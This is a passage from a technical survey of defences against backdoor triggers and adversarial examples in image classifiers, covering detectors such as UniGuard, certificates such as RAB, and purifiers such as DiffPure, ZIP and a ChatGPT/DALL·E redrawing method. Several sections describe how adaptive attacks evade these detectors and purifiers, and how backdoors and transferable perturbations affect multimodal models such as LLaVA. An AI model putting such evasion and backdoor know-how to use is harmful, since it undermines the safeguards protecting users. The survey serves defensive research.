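*ABDP*, by Yuan, Zhu and colleagues, uses the skew in adversarial examples to find a backdoor's target class. If untargeted attacks keep leading to "speed limit", the defender suspects that class is the target and trains a second network on every other class. A stickered stop sign resembles this network's training images more than a genuine speed-limit sign does. The defender can therefore use the second network to find images labelled "speed limit" that are likely to be poisoned, then use those images to make the original network unlearn the trigger.

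ABDP doesn't need a starting set of clean images. Yuan and colleagues report that it reduces attack success rates to 1% or less while keeping about 70% or more of the clean data. Their main results cover only backdoors, so ABDP, like I-BAU and Shared Adversarial Unlearning, is a backdoor defence that uses a technique from work on evasion.

### A certificate for both attacks

RAB and BagFlip offer a mathematical guarantee that can cover changes to the training set and the test image together. They extend randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of the test image and returns the most common label. To cover the training data too, the defender adds fresh noise to all the training images, trains a network on them, and repeats this many times. Each network then classifies a noisy copy of the test image, and the most common label is the final prediction.

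The mathematics treats the training set and the test image as one very long list of numbers. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the smoothing formula limits the combined l-2 size of all the attacker's changes:

√(‖δ_test‖² + ‖δ₁‖² + … + ‖δₙ‖²) < (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here δ_test is the change to the test image, and δ₁ to δₙ are the changes to the training images. As before, p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the most common answer and the runner-up. In an evasion attack, only δ_test is nonzero. In a backdoor attack, the attacker also changes some of the training images. An attacker who combines a trigger with a perturbation has to stay within the same total, so one certificate covers every mixture of the two.

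However, the guarantee covers only small changes. If 1,000 networks all predict the same class, the limit on the combined size of the changes is about 2.46σ at 99.9% confidence. With σ = 1, noise as large as the full range of pixel values, this just covers turning one black pixel white in a single training image and in the test image, a combined change of 2.45. Changing that pixel in 500 training images and the test image gives 38.8, which would require a σ of almost 16, enough noise to hide what the images show. At σ = 1, each of those 501 images could change by only 0.11, or 28 of the 255 steps in one colour value. Pixel noise also doesn't protect against changed labels, so a guarantee that covers relabelled images needs random changes to the labels as well.

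These certificates also require a lot of computing. Wei and colleagues estimate that training 1,000 networks of the kind they used on CIFAR-10 would take more than 600 hours on one graphics card and 620 gigabytes of storage. The defender must also have the training data, so someone who has only downloaded a finished network cannot use the certificates.

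## Can one detector catch both?

A detector that screens incoming images needs the finished network and some clean images, which is about all that someone who has downloaded a network is likely to have. It doesn't need the training data or a thousand extra networks. It also runs when the network is in use, the only stage that both attacks require.

Both kinds of image may leave traces in the network's activations. The early layers respond mostly to what is in the picture, so a stop sign produces much the same activations there with or without a perturbation or a yellow square. The last layer nevertheless gives "speed limit" the highest score. Somewhere in between, the activations must change from a pattern typical of stop signs to one typical of speed-limit signs; otherwise, as Fu and colleagues point out, the attack would fail.

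The argument shows that the altered stop sign takes a different route through the network from the same sign unaltered, but the detector never receives the unaltered picture for comparison. It has to judge whether the route is unusual among clean images, whose routes also vary. A muddy stop sign that the network misreads by accident also moves from its true class to another on its way through the network, so only experiments can show whether attacked images stand out.

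### Evasion detectors applied to triggers

*A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Detecting Malicious Examples of DNN Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) takes four detectors designed for evasion attacks and adapts them to backdoors.

Model mutation makes 100 copies of the network, adds random noise to the weights of each copy's fully connected layers and counts how many copies give an image a different label. With a little noise, most copies still classify an ordinary stop sign correctly, but many change the label of an adversarial example, which lies close to the decision boundary. The labels of triggered images rarely change at this noise level, so Jin and colleagues added a second stage that uses more noise and flags images whose labels are unusually stable. The noisier copies misclassify most ordinary images but still assign triggered ones to the target class.

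The activation-space method guesses a label at every layer. It compresses the layer's activations to 100 numbers, finds the five most similar clean images and takes their most common label. The guesses for an ordinary image usually settle early, whereas those for an altered image may switch from "stop sign" to "speed limit" late in the network. The method measures p, the rate at which the guess changes at each step for clean images. It then scores a new image by adding ln p for every step where the guess changes and ln(1 − p) for every step where it doesn't. If the rates over five steps are 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.02, an image whose guess never changes scores −0.76. One whose guess changes only at the first step scores −1.60, and one whose guess changes only at the fourth scores −3.70. The later change lowers the score more because it is rarer in clean images.

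Kernel density estimation compares the incoming image with clean images that have the label the network has just predicted. It uses the activations φ of the last hidden layer:

density = the average of exp(−‖φ(xᵢ) − φ(x)‖² / σ²) over the clean images xᵢ

With σ = 1, a clean image at distance 0.5 contributes 0.78 and one at distance 2 contributes only 0.02. A low density therefore means the image looks unlike other images in its predicted class. The fourth detector is the local-dimension estimate of Ma and colleagues, which Jin and colleagues also computed from clean images with the predicted label. Kernel density and local dimension each need only one threshold for both attacks.

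Jin and colleagues tested the detectors on four backdoored networks. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a detector assigns a random malicious image a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. Guessing would result in an AUC of 0.5. The first figure in each cell is for adversarial examples and the second is for triggered images.

| Network and trigger | Model mutation | Activation space | Kernel density | Local dimension |
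|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, white square | 0.98 / 0.93 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.85 / 1.00 | 0.93 / 0.97 |
| Traffic signs, white square | 0.94 / 0.82 | 0.85 / 0.96 | 0.80 / 0.99 | 0.91 / 0.99 |
| Faces, small square | 0.92 / 0.97 | 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.81 / 1.00 | 0.83 / 0.88 |
| Faces, watermark | 0.85 / 0.81 | 0.95 / 0.96 | 0.78 / 0.71 | 0.85 / 0.76 |

Before rounding, triggered images were easier to detect than evasion images in ten of the sixteen comparisons, harder in five and equally easy in one. Jin and colleagues attribute the advantage to triggered images lying further from genuine ones. An evasion attacker computes the smallest change for each image and stops just past the boundary. A trigger has to work on images of every class, so it tends to move them deep into the target region.

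The choice of attacks probably exaggerated this difference. The only evasion attack tested was Carlini and Wagner's, which searches for the smallest possible change. PGD with a full budget would have pushed images further. Three of the four triggers were compact squares. Three of the four detectors did worse on images with the fourth, a watermark spread across the whole face, than on adversarial examples.

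Some evasion detectors could not be adapted to catch backdoor attacks. Feature squeezing and a majority vote over noisy copies of the image both failed because the backdoor triggers survived smoothing and noise. A unified detector therefore can't rely on small changes to the image to disrupt an attack, which rules out a large family of evasion defences.

The study doesn't show how useful the four methods would be in practice. An AUC covers all thresholds and doesn't give the share of attacks caught at a false rejection rate of 1%. Model mutation took 230 milliseconds per digit, compared with 1.5 milliseconds to classify it. Jin and colleagues also didn't test the detectors against an attacker who knew about them, although Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had already defeated the local-dimension detector.

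### How UniGuard works

UniGuard, the detector that Fu and colleagues introduced in 2025, also follows an image through the layers, but it doesn't use labels. The defender prepares it with clean images only, in four steps:

1. Run each clean image through the network and record the activations of every convolutional layer. In ResNet-18 the first of these layers produces 65,536 numbers and the last 8,192. A technique called UMAP, which tries to keep similar images close together, reduces each layer's output to 400 numbers.
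2. Treat the resulting 18 lists as a sequence, as if each layer were a moment in time, and train an LSTM autoencoder on them. An LSTM is a network that processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a memory forward. The autoencoder's first half compresses the 7,200 numbers to a code z of 60, and its second half tries to rebuild the sequence from z. After training, the defender discards the second half.
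3. Apply a Fourier transform to z, which re-expresses the 60 numbers as a sum of waves of different frequencies.
4. Train a one-class detector, Deep SVDD, on the results. This is a small network that learns to map clean images into as small a ball as possible.

The preset false rejection rate determines the size of the ball. At a rate of 1%, for instance, about ten of 1,000 clean images would fall outside it. UniGuard puts each incoming image through the same first three steps and flags it if it lands outside the ball.

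Because the detector never trains on attacked images, it doesn't depend on the defender guessing the right attack. However, an alarm doesn't identify the kind of attack, and the two kinds need different responses. Rejecting the image is enough for an adversarial example, but a triggered image means that the network itself needs repair or replacement.

The reason for the third step, the Fourier transform, is not obvious. A Fourier transform normally describes measurements made in sequence, but the 60 entries of z have no such order because the autoencoder has already merged the layers. Fu and colleagues tested UniGuard without this step on source-specific dynamic triggers (SSDT), the partial backdoor whose trigger changes from image to image. Detection stayed at 99.08%, but the share of clean images wrongly flagged rose from about 1% to 3.98%.

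### What it caught

On CIFAR-10, with the false rejection rate preset at 1%, UniGuard detected between 98.7% and 99.4% of the images carrying any one of five triggers: the BadNets square, the Hello Kitty blend, WaNet, ISSBA and SSDT. It wrongly flagged between 0.58% and 1.04% of clean images, close to the preset rate.

At the same preset, UniGuard detected at least 96.0% of the adversarial examples that fooled these backdoored networks in each of the 35 combinations of seven evasion attacks and five backdoors. On a network without a backdoor, it detected at least 96.4%. These evasion results matter more to the case for a unified detector than the backdoor results, because the defender has to set one threshold without knowing which attack will come.

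UniGuard also worked on larger problems. On a ResNet-152 network, it caught 99.6% of SSDT images, and on Tiny-ImageNet it caught 99.3% of images with the BadNets square and at least 97.4% of adversarial examples from three attacks. It also worked on a network that estimates age from a photograph of a face and so has no predicted class to examine. With only 100 clean images to train the one-class detector, UniGuard still caught at least 99% of triggered images, though false rejections rose to 4.0%.

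For comparison, Fu and colleagues tested two specialist detectors of adversarial examples. NIC trains a small classifier at each layer and checks whether the predicted labels differ. ContraNet uses a generative model to redraw the image as a member of the predicted class, then compares the result with the original. If a network labels a perturbed stop sign "speed limit", the redrawn picture should look more like a speed-limit sign, and the mismatch reveals the attack. The table gives the share of adversarial examples each detector caught on a clean CIFAR-10 network at a preset rate of 5%. JSMA alters only the most influential pixels, and the Boundary Attack uses only predicted labels.

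| Detector | One-step gradient attack | PGD | JSMA | DeepFool | Boundary Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIC | 34.9% | 96.3% | 10.2% | 39.9% | 3.5% |
| ContraNet | 72.1% | 98.4% | 49.2% | 46.5% | 52.7% |
| UniGuard | 98.3% | 99.7% | 99.95% | 98.3% | 98.6% |

A detector that flagged 5% of images at random would have done slightly better than NIC against the Boundary Attack. But NIC's figures may be too low. Its published code did not run, so Fu and colleagues rebuilt NIC from another team's version, and NIC's designers normally allowed a higher false rejection rate of 10%.

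The specialist detectors did worse outside their specialities. NIC caught only 38% of images with the BadNets square at a preset rate of 1%. It had earlier detected the Trojan backdoor attack, but in that attack the trigger is computed from the network itself, much like a universal perturbation. TED, the backdoor detector that follows an image's nearest neighbours from layer to layer, caught 51.5% of adversarial examples from the one-step gradient attack. Even among backdoors, it caught only 55.7% of ISSBA images and 49.2% of images with the Hello Kitty blend.

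These cross-tests show that neither NIC nor TED can detect both kinds of attack, but they don't show that a defender needs a single detector. The obvious alternative is to run TED and ContraNet side by side, but Fu and colleagues did not test that combination. They also don't report ContraNet's results on triggered images. ContraNet might catch some of these too, because a stop sign with a trigger sticker contradicts the label "speed limit" just as a perturbed stop sign does.

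### Attackers who know about UniGuard

Fu and colleagues tested an attacker with full access to the LSTM encoder. For the backdoor, the attacker trains the network with a loss that also penalises the distance between the code of a triggered image, z(T(x)), and the code of the same image without the trigger, z(x). For evasion, the attacker searches for a perturbation that keeps the image's code close to that of the original. They also tested an attacker who knows only the detector's design and must develop the attack on a substitute encoder. The preset false rejection rate was 5% throughout.

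| Attack | Attacker has | Attacks caught | Clean images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSDT backdoor | The real encoder | 89.4% | 8.3% |
| SSDT backdoor | A substitute | 91.4% | 7.9% |
| JSMA evasion | The real encoder | 87.3% | 7.6% |
| JSMA evasion | A substitute | 90.6% | 7.0% |

The extra condition cut the evasion attack's success rate against the classifier from 85% to 16% on 2,000 images. If the detector missed 12.7% of the images that still fooled the classifier, the attack got past both on only about 2% of the original images.

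There is reason to think these attacks were weak. The backdoor attacker trained until the codes of a triggered image and its clean counterpart were less than 0.000012 apart. UniGuard's later steps receive only the code, and the Fourier transform stretches distances by at most √60, or about 7.7 times. If the codes were that close, the one-class detector would get almost the same input for both images, and should have flagged triggered images about as often as clean ones, roughly 8% of the time. It flagged 89% of them, so the attack probably did not achieve this closeness on the test images, unless the codes themselves are very small numbers.

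UMAP may be part of the problem, because it places a new image by comparing it with neighbouring ones and so gives an attacker no ready-made gradient to follow. Fu and colleagues don't explain how their attacker got round this. An attacker could train an ordinary network to imitate UMAP and then run PGD through the whole chain, using the kind of approximation Athalye and colleagues used against obfuscated gradients. Fu and colleagues report adaptive evasion results only for JSMA, so the effect of such an attack is unknown.

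The false rejection rate in the evasion test is also puzzling. It was 7% or more, compared with 3.6% to 5.0% in the earlier backdoor tests at a preset of 5%. An evasion attack changes neither the network nor the clean images, so it shouldn't change this rate. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

### What does the autoencoder contribute?

UniGuard depends almost entirely on its autoencoder. When Fu and colleagues removed it and gave the reduced activations directly to the one-class detector, detection of SSDT images at a preset false-positive rate of 1% fell from 99.0% to 1.8%, which is hardly better than flagging 1% of images at random.

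The paper concludes that the order of the layers carries information that earlier detectors overlooked. This may be right, but the result could also arise because Deep SVDD works badly on inputs of 7,200 numbers and well on inputs of 60. Testing an autoencoder that ignored the order of the layers, or an LSTM trained on the layers in shuffled order, would have helped to separate the two explanations, but the paper reports neither test. In a related experiment that limited the detector to five layers, layers spread evenly through the network worked best, catching 99.3% of SSDT images with 3.8% false rejections. This shows that it helps to cover the whole depth of the network, but not that the order of the layers matters.

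### Was UniGuard the first?

Fu and colleagues call UniGuard the first unified framework for detecting both attacks, but Jin and colleagues, whom they don't cite, had published one five years earlier. The older detectors share much of the idea, especially the activation-space method, which also looks for a change of direction between layers. UniGuard goes further by setting the false rejection rate in advance. Fu and colleagues also tested it on faint, changing and partial triggers, whereas Jin and colleagues used only fixed ones.

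*A Unified Hardware-based Threat Detector for AI Accelerators* (2023) describes an earlier detector, also called UniGuard, which measures fluctuations in a chip's power supply while the chip runs a network. Unlike the later UniGuard, it uses supervised learning to identify various types of threat, so it needs labelled training examples.

Replicating UniGuard's results matters more than settling whether it was first. Fu and colleagues promised to release their code on publication, but no independent test seems to have appeared. One would be valuable because the results are unusually even. The adversarial examples in the 35 combinations ranged from the coarse changes of a one-step attack to DeepFool's minimal ones, but every detection rate at the 1% preset was between 96.0% and 99.3%. The rival detectors' rates in the same paper varied by tens of percentage points from one attack to another.

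### Can trusted images explain the answer?

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, argue that an attacker can craft inputs that imitate normal activations, which would defeat detectors such as TED and, presumably, UniGuard. Their detector doesn't use activations, and instead examines how slight changes to the weights affect the network's loss on an image.

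The detector draws many sets of weights close to the trained ones. For each set, it records the loss on the incoming image, using the network's own prediction as the label, and the loss on each of a small set of trusted images. If two images depend on the same parts of the network, their losses should rise and fall together. Suppose the loss on a trusted speed-limit sign is 0.10, 0.30 and 0.20 under three sets of weights. A genuine speed-limit sign might give 0.15, 0.40 and 0.25, a correlation of 0.99. A stop sign with a yellow square might give 0.20, 0.22 and 0.30, a correlation of 0.19, because its predicted label depends on the network's response to the square. For image classifiers, the detector averages the correlations within each class of trusted images and takes the highest average. A low result means that the incoming image's losses do not closely follow those of any trusted class,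 which suggests that its prediction depends on different parts of the network.

Keenan and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why this should work on backdoors. Some changes to the weights quickly reduce accuracy on clean images, and others hardly affect it. To stay hidden, a backdoor must not reduce that accuracy, so it should depend mainly on the changes that hardly affect it, while ordinary classification depends on the others. The losses on triggered and clean images should therefore respond to different weight changes.

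They tested the detector on BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored networks, with seven attacks, four datasets and a poisoning rate of 5%. The measure was:

defence effectiveness = (fall in attack success rate − fall in clean accuracy + 1) / 2

A defence that does nothing scores 0.5, and one that cuts attack success from 100% to 4% while lowering clean accuracy by 4 points scores 0.96. The new detector averaged 0.93, and STRIP, the best of seven rivals, averaged 0.83. The comparison did not include UniGuard. Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best score on each test for both their detector and STRIP, which a defender without attacked images cannot do. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the new detector averaged 0.63 and STRIP averaged 0.59, although defences have less to gain at that rate if the backdoors are weaker.

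There is much less evidence on evasion attacks. Keenan and colleagues ran clean images, triggered images and adversarial examples made with PGD through one backdoored CIFAR-10 network, then drew a map that places images with correlated losses close together. The adversarial examples formed separate clusters beside the clean images of the same class. But the map uses all the test images at once, and the main results include no detection rate for adversarial examples, so these results don't show how many the detector would catch if images arrived one at a time.

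The theory also gives less reason for optimism about detecting evasion attacks, because it concerns something hidden in the weights, and an evasion attack on a clean network needs nothing hidden. If Ilyas and colleagues are right that perturbations exploit fragile features the network also uses on ordinary pictures, trusted images might explain an adversarial example rather well.

The method also needs more computation than activation-based detectors, because it runs the network many times with different weights. Keenan and colleagues suggest running an activation-based detector on every image and passing only the suspicious ones to theirs. But if an attacker imitated normal activations closely enough to pass the first detector, the image would never reach the second.

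## Can redrawing an image remove both?

Detectors such as UniGuard can only reject a suspicious image. Purification transforms every incoming image to remove anything an attacker may have added, then passes the result to the classifier. The defender doesn't need access to the classifier's weights or training data, or to know which attack to expect, so purification is an obvious candidate for a single defence. But it has to remove a yellow square as well as faint noise, while leaving the stop sign readable.

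### From compression to diffusion

JPEG compression, the usual way to make photograph files smaller, is one of the simplest purifiers. It divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and expresses each block as a sum of patterns, from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard. It then rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed step, usually with larger steps for finer patterns. If the step is 40 and a perturbation adds a fine pattern of strength 12 to a block that had none, rounding removes it, because 12 rounds to 0. But rounding can also enlarge a change, as it does when feature squeezing reduces the number of colour levels. If the perturbation raises a pattern's strength from 95 to 107, the strength rounds to 120 instead of 80, so a change of 12 becomes a change of 40. Lower quality settings use larger steps, which remove more of the perturbation and more of the picture.

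DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, uses a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to turn noise into photographs by removing a little noise at a time. DiffPure first adds noise to the incoming image x:

noisy image = √α · x + √(1 − α) · noise

It then runs the diffusion model from that point until the noise is gone. In the main CIFAR-10 tests, α was about 0.9. This setting keeps about 95% of each pixel value and adds random noise with a standard deviation of roughly 41 steps out of 255, which is much larger than a perturbation of 8 steps. The diffusion model then produces a plausible photograph that fits the noisy image, and plausible photographs rarely contain the attacker's pattern.

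Nie and colleagues proved that clean and adversarial images become statistically more alike as the noise increases. They also proved that the distance between the purified image and the clean one is at most the size of the perturbation plus two terms that grow with the noise. This limit explains why too much noise destroys the picture, but it is never smaller than the perturbation, so it doesn't guarantee that purification removes anything.

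In the original tests, DiffPure protected against several kinds of evasion attack, whereas adversarial training protected mainly against the kind used in training. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | No attack | Pixel values change by up to 8/255 | l-2 size up to 1 | Pixels move slightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on pixel values | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% |
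| Adversarial training on moved pixels | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% |
| DiffPure | 88.2% | 70.0% | 70.9% | 55.0% |

Nie and colleagues acknowledge that DiffPure is too slow for real-time use and that it cannot defend against changes of colour.

### Why a solid patch survives

Random noise hides a change to one pixel much better than it hides a change shared by a thousand neighbouring pixels. If noise with a standard deviation of 41 brightness steps is added to a white square of 32 by 32 pixels, any single pixel may look grey, but the noise mostly cancels out over all 1,024. The square's average brightness is off by only about 1.3 steps, so the noisy image still clearly contains a white square.

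Photographs contain plenty of labels, signs and sheets of paper, so a white square is plausible, and nothing in the diffusion model's training would lead it to remove one. An evasion perturbation also covers many pixels, and somebody who knew its exact pattern could find it under the noise in the same way, but the diffusion model has learned from photographs that don't contain that pattern. More noise would eventually hide the square, but it would also hide any part of the object of about the same size and contrast.

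JPEG compression has a similar weakness. It preserves a flat white block almost exactly, because the block has no fine detail to discard. A solid patch can therefore pass through both purifiers, whether it is a backdoor trigger or part of an evasion attack.

### Stronger attacks on DiffPure

An attacker who knows about DiffPure needs the gradient of the whole system, including the diffusion model. Computing it directly means storing every denoising step, which takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation. The gradient's accuracy depends on the accuracy of the numerical solver.

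Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced the adjoint method with an approximation that removes the same amount of noise in larger steps, few enough to store. They ran 200 steps of PGD on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, averaging the gradient over 20 random draws. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 74.4% with the adjoint gradient and 46.8% with theirs. Nie and colleagues had reported 70.6% under AutoAttack, compared with 65.2% for the best adversarially trained network of the same design without extra data. With the better gradient, DiffPure falls behind that network. The robust accuracy of GDMP, a related purifier, fell from 75.6% under an older adaptive attack to 24.1% under Lee and Kim's.

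Other researchers also found the original tests too weak. *DiffAttack* (2023) describes an attack designed to overcome the memory demands, randomness and unstable gradients of diffusion purifiers. *ADBM* (2024) recommends PGD with exact gradients and many random draws, and argues that the heavy computation is justified because it avoids a false sense of security.

Randomness is a further problem. DiffPure adds fresh noise each time, so the same image can get a correct label on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. If an adversarial example succeeds 20% of the time, a test that submits it once will usually record a failure, but an attacker who submits it ten times has an 89% chance of at least one success. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argue that single-attempt tests underestimate this risk. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, conclude that the protection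 of diffusion purifiers collapses once tests account for randomness and repeated submissions. They also argue that a gradient attack mainly manipulates the diffusion model, which then produces an adversarial image itself.

### Purification built for backdoors

Zero-shot image purification (ZIP) is meant to remove triggers without any examples of them. In *Black-box Backdoor Defense via Zero-shot Image Purification*, Shi, Du and colleagues (2023) first damage the image, usually by blurring it. A diffusion model then starts from pure noise and generates a sharp picture, using the damaged image as a guide.

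The method splits an image into the part the blur keeps and the part it removes. Suppose the blur replaces each block of four pixels with its average. A block with values 100, 110, 90 and 100 becomes four pixels of 100, and the diffusion model has to supply the missing differences of 0, +10, −10 and 0. It fills in detail typical of photographs, so a trigger made of fine detail is unlikely to return.

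A coarse trigger is harder to remove. Blurring turns a black block with one white pixel into a dark grey block with a value of about 64, but it doesn't change the inside of a large white square. Shi and colleagues' analysis shows that their basic method returns the clean image plus the blurred trigger and a small error. They therefore reduce the influence of the blurred image in the last steps, which gives the diffusion model some freedom to paint over the trigger.

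They tested ZIP on Imagenette, a ten-class selection from ImageNet:

| Trigger | Attack success without defence | Attack success with ZIP | Accuracy on triggered images with ZIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 94.5% | 7.6% | 84.0% |
| Blended picture | 99.9% | 8.4% | 78.4% |
| Patch trained to withstand image transformations | 72.9% | 10.9% | 86.5% |

ZIP's results may be even better than they look. Without a defence, attack success and accuracy on triggered images add up to about 110% for the first two attacks, so Shi and colleagues must have counted images that already belonged to the target class as successes. With ten classes, even a clean network would then have an attack success rate of nearly 10%. However, they used a weaker blur against the BadNets patch than against the other two triggers, and a defender wouldn't know which blur to choose. This matters little here, because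 the stronger blur also stopped the BadNets patch and lowered clean accuracy by only 1.3 points more than the weaker one.

Purification can also activate a backdoor. Shi and colleagues considered an attacker who runs triggered images through ZIP and poisons the training data with the purified images. The network then learns to respond to whatever the purifier leaves of the trigger. Without a defence, the original BadNets trigger worked on 24.0% of CIFAR-10 images, but when the defender used ZIP with the same transformations as the attacker, it worked on 79.9%. Shi and colleagues recommend varying the transformations. Blur alone reduced the success rate to 18.5%, but greyscale conversion alone left it at 73.5%.

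Later researchers also found weaknesses in purification. *BadToken* (2025) reports that enough of a trigger can survive ZIP to activate a backdoor in a model that describes pictures, especially if the trigger is a patch. *BDFirewall* (2025) says existing purification removes triggers incompletely and takes a lot of computation, and proposes removing them in stages according to how visible they are.

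### The imitation game

DiffPure and ZIP are both designed to recover the original photograph. Chang and colleagues drop this goal because the classifier needs only a picture of the same kind of object. In their "imitation game", a generative system uses the incoming image to draw a new one, which the classifier then labels.

They used ChatGPT with the image generator DALL·E and prompted it for a step-by-step imitation, "assuming no prior knowledge of the main object". The instructions were to observe the object's key features, form an internal representation of it and produce a photorealistic copy that people and machines can recognise.

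Redrawing should remove an evasion perturbation because little information passes from the photograph to the drawing. An uncompressed colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels takes up 150,528 bytes, while a 200-word description takes up about 1,200. Chang and colleagues call what passes between the two stages a latent representation and don't examine what it contains. If it resembles a written description, it is too small to record a tiny change to each of the 150,528 values. A patch could still survive, since "a white square in the corner" takes only a few words, but the prompt asks for the main object and gives the system no reason to include the square.

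The experiment used 100 Imagenette photographs, ten from each class. The classifier, a vision transformer, labelled all 100 correctly before any attack. Chang and colleagues ran the evasion attacks on a clean version of the classifier, with a budget of 8/255 for the gradient-based ones. They then planted a BadNets backdoor in a second version by poisoning 10% of the training images. The trigger was a white 32-by-32-pixel square in the bottom right corner, with the letters "AI" in the middle. A final attack combined this trigger with a PGD perturbation.

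Redrawing was compared with JPEG compression and DiffPure, each in a weak and a strong version. The table gives the classifier's accuracy with strong DiffPure and with redrawing.

| Defence | Gradient-based evasion | Backdoor | Backdoor and PGD together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong DiffPure | About 85–90% | 0% | 0% |
| Redrawing | 94–97% | 94% | 96% |

DiffPure failed on the backdoor, as expected with a solid patch. It also failed on the combined attack because the patch alone was enough to fool the classifier. The combined test is useful because Niu and colleagues tested only one change at a time, but it is easier than a test with AdvTrojan, in which neither change does anything alone.

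The results show that redrawing can stop both attacks in at least one setting. The backdoor tests leave out the target class and so cover only 90 photographs, too few to give a precise success rate. The figures of 94% and 96% differ by one photograph (85 and 86 correct), and with 85 correct, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 88% to 98%. But sampling error cannot explain the difference between 0% and 94%.

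The choice of defences to compare against matters more, because neither JPEG compression nor DiffPure was designed to remove a patch. ZIP was designed to do so, and Shi and colleagues had already tested it on Imagenette, where accuracy on images with a BadNets patch was 84.0%, only a point below the network's clean accuracy. This shows that purification can remove some patches without redrawing the image from scratch, though ZIP may not match redrawing on Chang and colleagues' white square, since the networks and triggers were different.

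### How much of the picture to keep

Imagenette makes redrawing look easier than it would be for many other tasks. Its classes include golf balls, churches, chain saws and parachutes, and almost any competent drawing of a church is easy to tell from one of a golf ball. Other tasks depend on finer details. A drawing of a speed-limit sign has to show the right number, a redrawn face would be no use for identifying a person, and a redrawn skin lesion might lose the irregular edge that a diagnosis depends on. The more closely the drawing has to follow the photograph, the more easily it can reproduce a trigger as well.

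In *SemPurify*, Yu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) also use a text-to-image model to purify images, but they guide it with both image tags and a more detailed numerical representation of the photograph. They report that this method reliably removes backdoors from classifiers and other kinds of model while keeping the information that later tasks need. SemPurify is the recent method most similar to the imitation game, though its stated purpose is to stop backdoors, not evasion.

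Chang and colleagues tested only one trigger. Redrawing would probably also remove WaNet's slight warp or a faint Hello Kitty, because a drawing does not reproduce the exact position and colour of each pixel. A trigger that is a real object would be harder to remove. For example, an attacker can train a face classifier to respond to a certain pair of sunglasses, and a faithful drawing of someone wearing them will include sunglasses. The drawn pair might differ enough from the original not to activate the backdoor, but the attacker can prepare for that by training the classifier with many similar pairs. Drawing only the main object wouldn't help if the trigger is a property of that object, such as an unusual colour.

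### Attacks on the agent

The evasion attacks in the experiment targeted only the classifier. Chang and colleagues did not test attacks designed to get through the redrawing, which they leave to future research. The figures of 94–97% therefore apply to an attacker who doesn't know about the defence.

An attacker who knows about the redrawing would try to fool the generative system instead of the classifier. Suppose a perturbation makes ChatGPT mistake a golf ball for a parachute. DALL·E then draws a convincing parachute, and the classifier correctly labels the drawing "parachute". A detector would find nothing wrong with the drawing, which contains neither a perturbation nor a trigger.

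ChatGPT's weights are secret, so an attacker cannot compute its gradient, but adversarial examples can transfer from other models. *Adversarial Confusion Attack* (Hościłowicz, 2025) used PGD to make images that each disrupted several open multimodal models, and the perturbations also worked on GPT-5.1, which was not used to compute them. Disrupting a model is easier than making it identify an image as a parachute, so this doesn't show that an attacker could choose what DALL·E draws. Zhang and colleagues' adversarial illusions are closer to what the attacker would need, because they give an image nearly the same embedding as a text the attacker chooses.

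The generative system could also have its own backdoor. *BadToken* gives an example in which a backdoored version of LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about pictures, described two dogs as two cats. A defender who worries about a downloaded classifier would therefore have to trust a much larger model, whose training data is even harder to inspect.

### Why not let the agent classify the image?

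If ChatGPT can recognise a golf ball well enough to have it redrawn, it could presumably also label it. Asking for the label would avoid the cost of drawing and the errors that drawing introduces, and would remove the backdoored classifier from the process. Chang and colleagues don't report how accurately ChatGPT labels the same attacked photographs, which would have been a simple comparison. Without it, readers can't tell whether the drawing adds any protection.

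Redrawing every image would also slow classification, because generating a picture typically takes seconds, while an image classifier usually needs milliseconds. Chang and colleagues tested only 100 photographs because of the service's query limits, and they do not report the time or price per image. Shi and colleagues made ZIP up to 39 times faster by purifying small images in batches or only when a quick detector finds them suspicious. Redrawing only suspicious images would also save money, but the defence would then depend on the detector. The service may also refuse some requests, and Chang and colleagues warn that rules against disinformation could restrict what a generative system may imitate.

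The best reason to keep the classifier is that it may have learned classes the generative system can't identify, such as the parts made by one factory. The system might still copy the shape of a part, and the classifier could then identify it from the drawing. This is presumably why the prompt tells ChatGPT to act as if it had never seen the object. But ChatGPT was almost certainly trained on many images of golf balls and churches, and an instruction cannot undo that training. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not properly test the method on unknown objects.

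A defender could also ask ChatGPT to label the image and compare its label with the classifier's. If the labels differ, the defender can reject the image or send it to a person. This would catch a backdoor trigger that affects only the classifier, and an attacker would have to make both models give the same wrong label to avoid detection. For familiar objects, this check would be cheaper than redrawing and might protect just as well.

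## What makes a single defence hard to build and test?

A defender who lacks what a defence requires cannot use it, however well it does in experiments. Chang and colleagues' redrawing method needs only the incoming image, but UniGuard needs the network's activations and RAB needs the whole training set.

### Who has access to what

A company that trains its own classifier has the training data, the weights and the activations. A buyer who downloads a finished network has the weights and can read the activations, but does not have the training data. Someone who uses a classifier through an API, an online service that takes in images and returns answers, has none of these. All three can usually collect some clean images of their own.

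| Defence | Training data | Weights | Activations | Clean images | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters such as spectral signatures | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Trainer |
| Adversarial training, including A-ABL | Yes | Yes | No | No | Trainer |
| Certificates for both attacks, such as RAB | Yes | Yes | No | No | Trainer |
| Repairs such as PUD and Shared Adversarial Unlearning | No | Yes | PUD only | Yes, though PUD tolerates some poisoned ones | Trainer, buyer |
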